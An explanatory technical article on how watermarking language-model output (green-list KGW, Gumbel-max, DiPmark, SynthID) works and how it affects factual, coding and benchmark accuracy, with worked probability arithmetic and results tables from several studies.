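# How Watermarking a Language Model's Output Affects Its Factual and Task Accuracy

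## How a green-list watermark changes what a model writes

A watermark for AI-written text is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. Readers cannot see it, but a program with the secret key can detect it and estimate how likely it is that a particular model produced the text. Watermarking creates this pattern by influencing which word comes next throughout an answer, without adding labels or hidden characters. The same influence might reduce accuracy, for example by making the model get a date wrong or write code that fails when it would otherwise have succeeded.

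The worry has become a practical one because Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary way to comply, calls for an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. By the Commission's count, the code had about 190 signatories by the end of July.

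Anthropic signed the code, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 Claude models with watermarked text. In *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic promises that the watermark has no practical effect on quality. Some critics argue that any influence on word choice makes text worse by definition. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. Experiments can test these claims, but interpreting the results requires some knowledge of how a model picks its words.

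### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 of them or more. At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results:

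p(k) = exp(l(k)) / Σ exp(l(i))

Suppose the vocabulary had two tokens, with logits of 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so their probabilities are about 88% and 12%. Logits of 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. A watermark that added the same amount to every logit would therefore not change the probabilities.

A decoding method then uses the probabilities to choose a single token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the 12% token in the example would come up about one time in eight. Many systems that sample also divide the logits by a temperature before the softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and makes the most probable token even more likely.

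The freedom to choose a token at a given step depends on the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. The standard formula, −Σ p log₂ p, gives zero when one token has all the probability and 3 bits when eight tokens share it equally. Anthropic's example of high entropy is "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" and most readers would not care which.

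For the opposite case, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use a line of code:

`for(i=0;i<n;i++) sum+=array[i]`

In a line of code such as a standard loop, the first few tokens more or less determine the rest. This low entropy causes two problems for a watermark. A human programmer and a model would write the same line, so nothing in it distinguishes them. And if the watermark is strong enough to force an unexpected token, the result is probably a bug, whereas in prose it might just read as an odd word.

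### The green list

The watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed goes by the name KGW, after the first three authors, and most later studies use it as a point of comparison. Its standard version, the "soft" one, repeats five operations for every token:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. A hash function, which scrambles an input into a number that looks random but comes out the same every time, takes the preceding token together with the secret watermark key. The number it produces seeds a random number generator.
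3. The generator splits the vocabulary in two. A share γ (gamma) of the tokens goes on the green list and the rest go on the red list.
4. The program adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
5. Softmax turns the altered logits into probabilities, and the program samples the next token from them.

The new token then becomes the preceding token for the next round, which has a new split, so a word that is green after "and" may well be red after "very". Because the generator is pseudorandom, anyone with the key can rebuild each split later.

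The watermark splits tokens into green and red lists at random, regardless of meaning. "Overcast" and "grey" may land on different lists, and the correct answer to an exam question may land on the red one. With γ at 0.25, a setting in the original paper, any given token has a 75% chance of being red.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies its exponential by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. Say the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a probability of 50% each. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, a δ of 2 changes the split to 88% and 12%. If both are green or both are red, the split stays even. In the line of code, the expected token's logit is so much higher than the others that adding 2 to theirs barely changes its probability. A correct token on the red list still loses some probability, and it loses more when its logit is closer to the others.

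Kirchenbauer and colleagues call the watermark adaptive because it acts more strongly where many tokens would serve than where only one would. They developed it from a cruder "hard" version, which splits the vocabulary in half and bans the red half. They illustrate the problem with "Barack", which in many bodies of text almost always precedes "Obama". When "Obama" falls on the red list, the hard version prevents the model from writing it there.

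The hard version was a proof of concept, but benchmarks still include it, often alongside the soft one. The two behave so differently on exact answers that readers can infer little about soft KGW from a result for the hard version.

Both γ and δ affect the strength of the soft watermark. A higher δ pushes more of the text onto green tokens. A lower γ makes green tokens rarer in ordinary writing, so each one is stronger evidence of a watermark, but also leaves fewer good words on the green list. Most studies vary δ.

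### Counting green tokens

The detector does not need the language model. With the key and the hash function, it goes through a text token by token, rebuilds each split and counts how many tokens are green. Someone who writes without the key will hit the green list about as often as chance allows, a share γ of the time. The detector measures how far the count exceeds that expectation:

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

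T is the number of tokens, γT is the green-token count expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count.

The original paper shows a 36-token passage that a model wrote with γ at 0.25 and δ at 2. Nine of the tokens would be expected to be green by chance, but 28 are. Dividing the excess of 19 by the standard deviation, √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) or about 2.6, gives a z-score of about 7.3. The probability of an unwatermarked text scoring that high is well below one in a trillion.

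Longer texts are much easier to detect, because the expected surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to T while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. Higher entropy also makes detection easier. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 texts of 200 tokens each with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, setting γ to 0.5 and δ to 2. At a threshold of z = 4, the detector flags a text if it has about 128 or more green tokens. Based on the entropy of the texts, their theory predicted an average of at least 142. The actual average was 159.5, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. Most of those it missed had low entropy, typically because the model was repeating memorised text.

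The count has a weakness: it treats tokens as independent draws. A news article that mentions Barack Obama forty times repeats the same pair of tokens, and "Obama" has the same colour each time. If that colour is green, an article written by a human could be mistaken for machine output. The proposed remedy is to count a repeated pair only once.

At z = 4, the detector should wrongly flag about 3 unwatermarked texts in 100,000. A lower threshold catches more watermarked text but also wrongly flags more unwatermarked text. A claim that a detector "catches 95%" is therefore incomplete without the false-positive rate. Many studies report the TPR at 1% FPR, which is the true-positive rate, or share of watermarked texts caught, when the threshold is set to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts. For KGW, that threshold is in theory a z of about 2.3, or 117 green tokens out of 200 when γ is 0.5. This measure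 is convenient for research, but a university screening a million essays would want a much stricter threshold, since 1% would mean 10,000 false accusations.

### Schemes that replace the dice

KGW changes the model's token probabilities, while a second family of watermarks keeps them and changes only the source of randomness used to pick each token. Anthropic compares the second approach to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as unpredictable to the players as before, but someone who knows pi can recognise the sequence in a record of the game.

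Gumbel-max sampling, the oldest of these schemes, dates to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The program uses the key and the recent tokens to give each candidate token a pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. Averaged over many keys, each token is chosen with probability exactly p, but the same key and context always produce the same token.

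DiPmark uses the key to shuffle the vocabulary and lays the tokens' probabilities end to end in that order. It then moves some probability from the start of this sequence to the end. Any token is as likely to fall near one end as near the other, so its gains and losses cancel out when averaged over all keys.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and on which Anthropic based Claude's watermark, chooses each token through a tournament. The program draws candidate tokens from the model's own distribution, with repeats allowed, and gives each a score that depends on the key. The higher-scoring token wins each match, with ties broken at random, and the winner of the last round goes into the text.

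Whether the tournament preserves the model's distribution depends on how many candidates (called "leaves" in the papers) compete in each match. For example, suppose the model assigns 90% probability to the right token and 10% to one other token, the tournament has one match, and each token's score is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Scores | Right token's chance, two candidates | Right token's chance, three candidates |
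|---|---|---|
| Right token scores higher | 99% | 99.9% |
| Rival scores higher | 81% | 72.9% |
| Tie (half of all cases) | 90% | 90% |
| Average over keys | 90% | 88.2% |

With two candidates, the likelier token's average probability is still exactly 90%, but with three it falls below that. The larger tournament makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts the token probabilities. "SynthID" in a results table can mean either version, so readers may need to check which one was used.

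*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026), a study of watermarks in medical answers, calls KGW and its relatives "distortionary" and calls basic Gumbel-max, DiPmark and two-leaf SynthID "distortion-free". It also points out that the "distortion-free" guarantee holds only on average over all possible keys, and only if the hash never produces the same number twice. A provider normally runs one key. In the two-candidate tournament above, a user gets the right token 81% of the time when the key favours the rival, even though other users get it 99% of the time when the key favours the right token. "Distribution-preserving", the other common name, is perhaps less misleading.

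These schemes also cannot watermark greedy output, because they need randomness and greedy decoding has none. KGW can, because δ can raise a green token above a red one that would otherwise have ranked first.

### Measuring the cost

A watermark's effect on accuracy is the difference it makes to the same model on the same prompts. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, a study of factual errors, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure this with a paired comparison. They run each question with and without the watermark, keeping the supplied text, decoding settings and schedule of random seeds fixed, and subtract the watermarked accuracy from the clean accuracy. If 70 out of 1,000 answers turn from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 4 percentage points.

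Subtracting the improvements matters because sampling is random. Two runs of an unwatermarked model with different seeds will also disagree on some questions, so counting only the newly wrong answers would attribute that noise to the watermark. For the same reason, a single pair of answers, one right and one wrong, is very little evidence of an effect. Many earlier studies reported perplexity instead of accuracy. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, which is closer to fluency than to truth.

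Comparing two watermarks is harder. Any scheme can look harmless if the watermark is weak enough, but then the detector stops working too. Using equal parameter values doesn't solve this, because tournament sampling has no δ, and the same δ produces a different signal with a different γ or model.

In *WaterBench*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared watermarking schemes at equal strength, defined as the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches. They tuned each scheme's parameters to reach a target strength, then scored its answers on nine kinds of task. The results at targets of 70% and 95% differed so much that an unmatched comparison could easily have put the wrong scheme ahead.

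Comparing watermarks at matched detectability has since become common practice, but studies use different levels. *WaterSearch* (2025) reuses the 95% target. Ye and colleagues tune six schemes to detection rates of 50%, 90% and 98% at a 1% false positive rate, while Rieff and colleagues audit each scheme at the weakest setting that reaches 99%. A watermark that seems to do little harm in one study and much more in another may have been run at different strengths.

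Two papers can report the same detection rate for watermarks of different strengths. Tu and colleagues flag a text at z = 4, a much stricter test than a 1% false positive rate, so they need a stronger watermark to reach 95% than the newer papers do. They also match watermarks by their average detection rate over all tasks, and the rate varies widely between tasks. On Llama2-7B-chat, a small open model from Meta, soft KGW came out at 94.9% overall. The detector caught all of the long-form answers but only about 80% of the short answers to reasoning and coding questions.

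## What the mathematics predicts about errors

Arithmetic can partly predict how much damage a watermark of a given strength will do. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, γ and δ determine how far a green-list watermark can move p. The same arithmetic extends to whole answers, but only under assumptions that real text does not fully meet.

### One correct token

Let α stand for e^δ, the factor by which the watermark multiplies a green token's weight in the softmax, and let G be the total probability that the correct token's green rivals had before the watermark. The correct token's new probability is:

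- on the red list: p / (1 + (α − 1)G)
- on the green list: αp / (1 + (α − 1)(p + G))

The watermark raises the weight of every green token by the same factor and leaves the weights of red tokens unchanged. This makes green tokens more likely relative to red ones but doesn't change the odds between two green tokens.

With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, α is about 7.39. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.95 and many other tokens share the remaining 0.05 evenly, so the green ones total 0.025. If the correct token is red, its probability falls to 0.95 / (1 + 6.39 × 0.025), or about 0.82. If it is green, its probability rises to about 0.97. The two colours are equally likely, so its average probability is about 0.895.

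The token is as likely to gain as to lose, but it loses 13 percentage points in one case and gains only 2 in the other, because a token at 95% has little room to rise. The same formulas give these results at other levels of confidence:

| Original probability | If red | If green | Average | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.3% | 63.8% | 41.5% | 8.5 |
| 75% | 41.7% | 84.1% | 62.9% | 12.1 |
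| 95% | 81.9% | 97.1% | 89.5% | 5.5 |
| 99% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 1.3 |
| 99.9% | 99.58% | 99.94% | 99.76% | 0.14 |

The loss peaks at around 75%, where the model has a clear favourite but also real alternatives.

An even split among the rivals is the least favourable case on average. If a single rival holds the whole 5%, the two tokens share a colour half the time and their probabilities don't change, so the correct token's average probability is slightly higher, at about 90%. But when the correct token is red and its only rival is green, its probability falls from 95% to 72%, a larger drop than in the unlucky case with an even split. This could happen with a date that has one plausible alternative.

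### Two hundred tokens in a row

When the correct token has a probability of 99.9%, an average loss of just 0.14 percentage points more than doubles the chance of an error, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 420. This is the effect when δ is 2. For nearly certain tokens, with γ at 0.5 and the rivals' probability split evenly between the green and red lists, the watermark multiplies the error rate by roughly (2 + e^δ + e^−δ)/4, which is about 1.3 when δ is 1, 2.4 when δ is 2 and 38 when δ is 5.

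Small error rates add up in a long answer. Suppose a program or calculation needs 200 such tokens to all be right. Without the watermark, the model succeeds with probability 0.999^200, or about 82%. The probability falls to 0.9976^200, or about 62%, with δ at 2, and to below 0.1% with δ at 5.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that the model cannot recover from an error and that the program samples from the full distribution. In practice, unexpected tokens often do less damage than the calculation implies. The model may correct a mistake later in its working, and many unexpected tokens are harmless, such as a different variable name that the rest of the code uses consistently.

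Errors can also be more likely than the independence assumption implies. Ye and colleagues split the watermark's effect on a factual token into the direct effect at that token's own step and the "prefix-induced drift" caused by earlier changes in wording. In their illustration, the watermark replaces "meeting" with "session". The new word is harmless in itself, but it changes the model's later scores and narrows the lead of the correct date, "May 12", over "May 21". When they switched the watermark off at factual tokens and left it on elsewhere, the model's attention to the supporting facts still fell as the watermark in the preceding text became stronger. If p declines over the course of an answer, multiplying 200 equal probabilities understates the damage.

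### Why decoding settings matter

Under greedy decoding, the watermark changes a choice only if the top token is red, another token is green and the gap between their logits is smaller than δ. A logit gap of 2 means that one token is 7.4 times as probable as the other. When δ is 2, the watermark therefore cannot displace a token whose probability exceeds 88%, because even a token with all the remaining probability would have a logit more than 2 lower. In the 200-token example, greedy output would not change, while sampled output loses 20 points.

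For less certain tokens the comparison reverses, and greedy decoding loses more accuracy than sampling. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%. Without the watermark, greedy decoding always picks the correct token. With it, greedy decoding picks the alternative whenever that token is green and the correct one is red. This happens a quarter of the time, so accuracy at this step drops from 100% to 75%. Under sampling, accuracy drops from 60% to about 57%.

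Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran a small test under greedy decoding, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2. They asked two open models 50,000 questions from TriviaQA and counted exact matches with the accepted answers. Accuracy fell from 37.4% to 33.6% for FLAN-UL2 and from 29.6% to 25.9% for BLOOMZ. They describe this as roughly a worst case, because in an answer of 5 to 10 tokens the watermark can only do nothing or push the model off its top choice. That description is reasonable for short answers in which the model is moderately confident, but for a long chain of nearly certain tokens, sampling is riskier than greedy decoding.

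Most systems use settings between these extremes. Ye and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90%. If a program discards tokens before it adds δ, a token at 95% is the only one left, so the watermark cannot change the choice. If the program adds δ first, the same token may fall to 82%, and top-p then keeps some of the other tokens too.

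The order in which the program adds δ and divides by the temperature also matters. For example, the correct token might be red with a probability of 95% and have one green rival at 5%. With a δ of 2 and a temperature of 0.7, the correct token ends up at 79% if the program adds δ first and 90% if it divides first. Two studies with the same model, γ and δ can therefore find different losses because their code applies these steps in a different order.

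### A limit on surprise

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also proved a general limit on the watermark's effect, Theorem 4.3 of their paper. It concerns surprise, which for a token of probability p is −ln p. The average surprise of a model at its own choices is its entropy, here in natural logarithms. The average surprise of the original model at the watermarked model's choices is called the cross-entropy. The theorem as printed omits the minus signs, which makes the inequality point the wrong way. With the signs put right, it reads:

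−E[Σ p̂(k) ln p(k)] ≤ (1 + (α − 1)γ) × (−Σ p(k) ln p(k))

Here p̂(k) is the watermarked probability of token k, and E is the average over all random splits into green and red. The expected cross-entropy is at most 1 + (α − 1)γ times the original entropy. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, this factor is about 4.2.

The theorem holds because the watermark multiplies a green token's probability by at most α and never raises a red token's. A token is green with probability γ, so on average its probability grows by a factor of at most γα + (1 − γ), the factor in the theorem.

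The theorem gives only an upper limit, which rises and falls with the entropy of the original text. The limit is very loose because perplexity is e raised to the average surprise, so a text with a perplexity of 3 could reach about 100 without exceeding it. *BiMarker* (2025), a later watermarking paper, instead treats the theorem as giving the actual perplexity of watermarked text and concludes that this perplexity depends only on γ and δ.

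Even a tight limit on surprise would be only weak evidence that the text is correct. If a model gives "May 12" a probability of 55% and "May 21" 45%, their surprises are 0.60 and 0.80. If May 12 is the correct date, writing "May 21" instead adds only 0.20. An unusual but accurate synonym could add much more.

The proof is more informative about errors than the theorem. Its inequality holds for every token, including wrong ones, so the chance of a wrong choice at a single step can grow by a factor of at most 4.2 on average. When the correct token has a probability of 95%, this bound allows the error rate to rise from 5% to as much as 21%, compared with 10.5% in the even-split calculation.

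### Hard to mark and easy to damage

The watermark also needs entropy to produce a signal. To predict how strong the signal will be, Kirchenbauer and colleagues defined a measure called spike entropy:

S = Σ p(k) / (1 + z·p(k))

The constant z depends on γ and δ and is about 0.76 when γ is 0.5 and δ is 2. The denominator of each term grows with p(k), so one dominant token contributes less to the sum than many unlikely tokens with the same total probability. At these settings, S ranges from 0.57, when one token is certain, to almost 1, when the probability is spread evenly over a large vocabulary.

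Their Theorem 4.2 states that the expected share of green tokens is at least γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ) times the average spike entropy. The multiplier here is 0.88, so the guaranteed share ranges from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 88%. The 200-token texts in their experiment had an average spike entropy of 0.807, which gives the prediction of at least 142 green tokens. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) considers a case with a spike entropy of 0.608, for which the theorem guarantees only 107 green tokens out of 200, short of the 128 that a threshold of z = 4 requires.

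In low-entropy text, the watermark adds little detectable signal relative to the errors it causes. Reaching z = 4 takes about 28 tokens on average when thousands of tokens are equally likely, but about 660 when every step has one token at 95% and evenly split rivals. In the example with 200 tokens at 99.9%, the watermark barely helps detection, adding an average of 0.36 green tokens to a count with a standard deviation of about 7, yet it lowers the chance of a fully correct answer by 20 percentage points.

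Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote that, under the soft rule, the watermark has almost no effect when there is one clear best word. This is true of a single token, and under greedy decoding the watermark never changes the choice when the best word's probability is above 88%. Under sampling, the claim is misleading for long answers, because a small absolute change can still more than double the error rate. They also point out that a low-entropy stretch inside a longer passage need not prevent detection, since the surrounding text can supply the green tokens. That is a good reason to leave such stretches unmarked, as *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) does for code by applying an entropy threshold.

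### What distribution-preserving watermarks guarantee

KGW lowers the token's average probability from 95% to 89.5%. A distribution-preserving watermark keeps it at 95%, and under the right conditions this also protects the accuracy of whole answers. *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this argument. It requires that, for any prompt, every complete text has the same probability, averaged over all keys, as it would without the watermark.

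Each text x has a score f(x), such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected score is the sum of f(x) times the probability of x over all possible texts. If watermarking doesn't change any text's average probability, it doesn't change the expected score. This holds for any score that depends on one text at a time, including exam accuracy and the share of programs that pass their tests.

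The distribution-preserving guarantee also covers prefix drift. Early wording steers later wording in ordinary sampling too, and under the guarantee the watermarked model produces each sequence of words with the same probability as the original. Ye and colleagues nevertheless measured losses with several schemes that preserve the distribution in theory. If such a loss is more than noise, at least one condition of the guarantee must have failed in the experiment.

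One condition of the guarantee is that the rule preserves the probabilities at every step. Tournament sampling meets this condition with two candidates but not with three. Some schemes also have a strength setting that takes them outside the guarantee. For example, *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) derives a stronger version of Gumbel-max with the same average effect as raising the temperature. At a strength of 0.5 on the paper's scale, a token with a probability of 95% and a single rival would fall to about 88%.

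The steps within a text must also use independent random numbers, but most schemes reuse the same number whenever the last few tokens recur. To fix this, Hu and colleagues proposed watermarking a token only if its context is new and sampling normally otherwise, as *BiMark* (2025) summarises. Without this check, the guarantee does not hold even for a single answer.

A provider that uses a single key does not get the average over keys, but the results of different questions can average out instead if their contexts differ.

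Suppose that every answer on a hypothetical exam is "yes" or "no", the model always gives the right answer a probability of 70%, and "yes" is right half the time. The watermark lays the two probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with "yes" first, and picks the answer whose segment contains a pseudorandom number r. If r depends only on the key and the preceding text "Answer:", r is the same for every question.

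When r is between 0.3 and 0.7, the model gets every question right. When r is below 0.3 it always answers "yes", and when r is above 0.7 it always answers "no", so it scores 50% in both cases. The average score over all keys is exactly 70%, consistent with the guarantee, but no single key scores 70%, and adding more questions does not bring a key's score closer to that average. Real answers vary more in their wording, so the effect would normally be smaller. Still, an experiment that runs one key on a test with a rigid answer format could find a large loss or gain caused by that particular key.

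*Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) finds that watermarking schemes with the same average can differ in how likely they are to produce unsatisfactory low-entropy text, and proposes a scheme that is less likely to do so.

### Asking the same question twice

The argument from Hu and colleagues covers a single answer to a prompt, but some uses of language models depend on several. A user may press "regenerate" after a bad answer, or a program may collect five answers and take a majority vote. If each answer to a yes/no question is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If the watermark makes all five answers identical, accuracy stays at 70%, even though the guarantee for single answers still holds.

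*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between preserving the distribution of one token, of one text and of many texts together. It shows that existing schemes can preserve the distribution of one text but not of many texts together, because a single secret key eventually runs out of distinct random seeds.

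Using a new secret key for every answer would avoid the repeats, but the detector would have to try every key. If each test has a false-positive rate of 1%, trying 100 keys raises the overall rate to about 63%. Limiting the number of keys makes repeats inevitable. Wu and colleagues prove that any signal that survives a repeated seed must bias the output.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, prove a related result, that no detectable watermark with a fixed key can preserve the model's distribution when someone repeats the same prompt many times. They also tested watermarks with only one answer to each of 1,000 prompts. On machine translation, they measured BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation. The unwatermarked model scored 20.2, and KGW scored 19.9 with δ at 1 and 17.9 with δ at 2. All but one of the distribution-preserving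 schemes scored between 20.1 and 20.7, which fits the theory. The exception, ITS-Edit, scored 18.0, about as low as KGW at its strongest setting in the test, so a scheme that preserves the distribution in theory may not do so in a particular implementation.

### The price of a detectable signal

Gloaguen and colleagues treat watermark design as an optimisation problem, maximising the detector's expected score while keeping distortion within a set limit. The best design depends on the measure of distortion. One common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. If the limit on KL divergence applies separately to every key, the optimal watermark is the green-list rule, with its constant δ for every green token. No other rule yields more expected green tokens for the same divergence.

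This does not make KGW optimal for accuracy, because KL divergence does not depend on which tokens are correct. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, watermarking a choice among thousands of equally good words is harmless but produces a divergence of 0.33. Putting a correct token on the red list lowers its probability from 95% to 82%, yet the divergence is only 0.17.

If the limit applies only to the average over keys, a watermark can heavily distort the probabilities under each key as long as the distortions cancel out across keys. Gumbel-max is the strongest scheme of this kind that preserves the average exactly, given its particular random scores and a detector that adds them up. This strength comes with less varied output. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that, when the scores come from a continuous distribution, there is always an optimal scheme of this type in which the key and context fully determine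 each token.

They confirmed the pattern by generating 100 answers to each of 100 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Among watermarks tuned to detect 95% of watermarked text while wrongly flagging 1% of unwatermarked text, those with the best perplexity tended to produce the most repetitive sets of answers. This may suit someone who wants one answer, but it could reduce accuracy for someone who relies on voting among several.

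Every watermarking scheme needs entropy in the model's output. *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (2024) proves that the original model's distribution sets a minimum rate of missed detections for any watermark, and that allowing more distortion can lower this minimum. A distribution-preserving scheme therefore gets hardly any signal from a nearly certain token, though it does the token no harm on average. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies a scheme designed for low-entropy text, but its proof that the watermark survives random word substitutions still requires a minimum share of tokens with enough entropy.

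Gloaguen and colleagues also compared their watermarks by accuracy on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and a mathematics benchmark, GSM8K. A new scheme that limits the average increase in surprise over all keys had the best trade-off between accuracy and detection, ahead of both Gumbel-max and SynthID. However, the detection rates came from 200-token replies to everyday questions, where entropy is usually higher than in code. The comparison therefore shows how much accuracy a model loses on code and mathematics when its watermark is strong enough to detect in prose, but not how often a detector would identify watermarked code.

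## Benchmark comparisons across many kinds of task

The first broad tests of these predictions came out in 2023 and 2024. Researchers gave open models standard sets of questions, translations and programming problems, with and without a watermark, and compared the scores. The models are now old. LLaMA 30B, one of the stronger ones, solved 35% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, while leading models now solve nearly all of them. But the studies still cover more kinds of task than most newer work, and part of the drop in scores they found comes from the watermark's rule and the wording of the prompt, regardless of the model.

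### Questions from memory

A closed-book question asks a model to recall a fact without consulting any text. In the TriviaQA test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, watermarking lowered the accuracy of both FLAN-UL2 and BLOOMZ by just under 4 percentage points, a net loss of about one correct answer in ten for FLAN-UL2 and one in eight for BLOOMZ. F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell by 3.7 and 3.1 points respectively. The watermark was also practically undetectable, with average z-scores of 0.40 and 0.26 against a usual threshold of 4.

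Kirchenbauer and colleagues had expected little loss of accuracy. They reasoned that a model usually gives a high probability to a fact it has learned, and that when no answer has a high probability, the watermark is as likely to favour the true answer as a false one. The second part of this argument fails under greedy decoding, where the watermark can only keep the model's first choice or replace it with a lower-ranked one, which is less often right.

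Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested closed-book recall alongside mathematics and code. They ran three sizes of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, on six benchmarks, with KGW at a δ of 1 and greedy decoding. They also varied the hash window, the number of preceding tokens that determine each green list. These are their KGW scores, in per cent, for two of the seven windows:

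| Model and window | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MathQA | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no watermark | 21.7 | 56.9 | 10.3 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 18.0 | 20.5 |
| 7B, 1 token | 19.5 | 55.3 | 11.1 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| 7B, 4 tokens | 20.2 | 55.1 | 10.8 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 19.1 |
| 13B, no watermark | 28.2 | 63.6 | 17.2 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 23.0 | 25.3 |
| 13B, 1 token | 25.1 | 62.2 | 17.3 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 21.2 | 24.0 |
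| 13B, 4 tokens | 24.5 | 62.2 | 16.8 | 4.1 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| 30B, no watermark | 33.5 | 70.0 | 35.1 | 6.8 | 20.1 | 29.8 | 32.6 |
| 30B, 1 token | 31.6 | 69.0 | 35.6 | 7.5 | 20.7 | 28.8 | 32.2 |
| 30B, 4 tokens | 31.6 | 68.7 | 34.1 | 7.0 | 22.6 | 28.8 | 32.1 |

Fernandez and colleagues concluded that watermarking does not significantly affect performance, but also that it may introduce factual errors that perplexity and similarity scores capture poorly. Fernandez's doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), repeats both conclusions.

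The average scores in the table change by at most 1.4 points, but scores on the two closed-book benchmarks fall in every row, and they fell in all 21 KGW runs. The 13B model lost about a tenth of its correct answers on Natural Questions. Code scores are much noisier. At a window of two tokens, the 7B model's HumanEval score dropped from 12.8% to 6.7%, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference is ten programs. At other windows, the 30B model solved more problems with the watermark than without it.

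Fernandez and colleagues also suggested that watermarking lowers the scores of larger models less. The 30B model fits this pattern, losing less than a point on average. But over all seven windows, the 13B model lost slightly more than the 7B model (1.5 points against 1.3), so only the 30B result supports the trend.

A more serious limitation is that the small average losses were measured with a watermark too weak for most providers to find useful. In a separate test on chatbot replies, with a strict limit of one false alarm per 100,000 texts, the detector caught at best 2% of watermarked texts at a δ of 1 and about 40% at a δ of 2.

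The same paper reports almost no loss for Gumbel-max sampling, but this result is hard to interpret. The 7B model scored 12.8% on HumanEval in all seven Gumbel-max runs, the same as without a watermark, and the 13B model's score never changed either. If the program had been drawing tokens at random, a few solutions would have changed between passing and failing from run to run. Scores this stable suggest that the decoding settings left almost no randomness, in which case Gumbel-max would have left almost no watermark signal.

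### WaterBench

WaterBench, by Tu and colleagues, compares watermarks at matched detection rates. They sorted its nine tasks by input and answer length, because a detector has more text to analyze in a long answer. Eight tasks have 200 examples each, and the ninth, instruction following, has 805.

Short factual answers are scored with F1, and long answers and summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text reappears in the same order. Code completions are scored by their similarity to the original line. For open-ended instructions, GPT-4 chose between the model's reply and one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons the model won.

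These are the results for soft KGW on Llama2-7B-chat, with the share of texts that the detector caught in brackets:

| Category | No watermark | 70% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short input, short answer: recalling entities and concepts | 17.8 | 13.8 (0%) | 7.7 (90%) |
| Short input, long answer: general and financial questions | 21.3 | 19.4 (100%) | 9.9 (100%) |
| Long input, short answer: reasoning over documents, code | 37.5 | 20.6 (41%) | 19.8 (80%) |
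| Long input, long answer: summaries | 23.3 | 20.2 (92%) | 10.2 (100%) |
| Open-ended instructions | 54.7 | 19.0 (95%) | 0.6 (99%) |
| All tasks | 28.3 | 18.6 (71%) | 10.7 (95%) |

The losses were far larger than any in the LLaMA tests. At the 95% target, factual recall fell by 57% and instruction following by 99%. InternLM-7B, the other model in the study, did even worse, with recall down 76%.

Much of this follows from the target Tu and colleagues set, an average detection rate of 95%. The reference answers in the recall tasks average about three tokens for entities and fewer than two for concepts. A three-token answer that is entirely green has a z-score of √(3(1 − γ)/γ), which is only 1.7 when γ is 0.5. To reach the threshold of 4, γ would have to be below 0.16, or the model would have to write a longer answer than the question needs. Meeting that average with tasks like these included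 therefore requires an extremely strong watermark, and the same setting then applies to the long answers, where a much weaker one would be enough.

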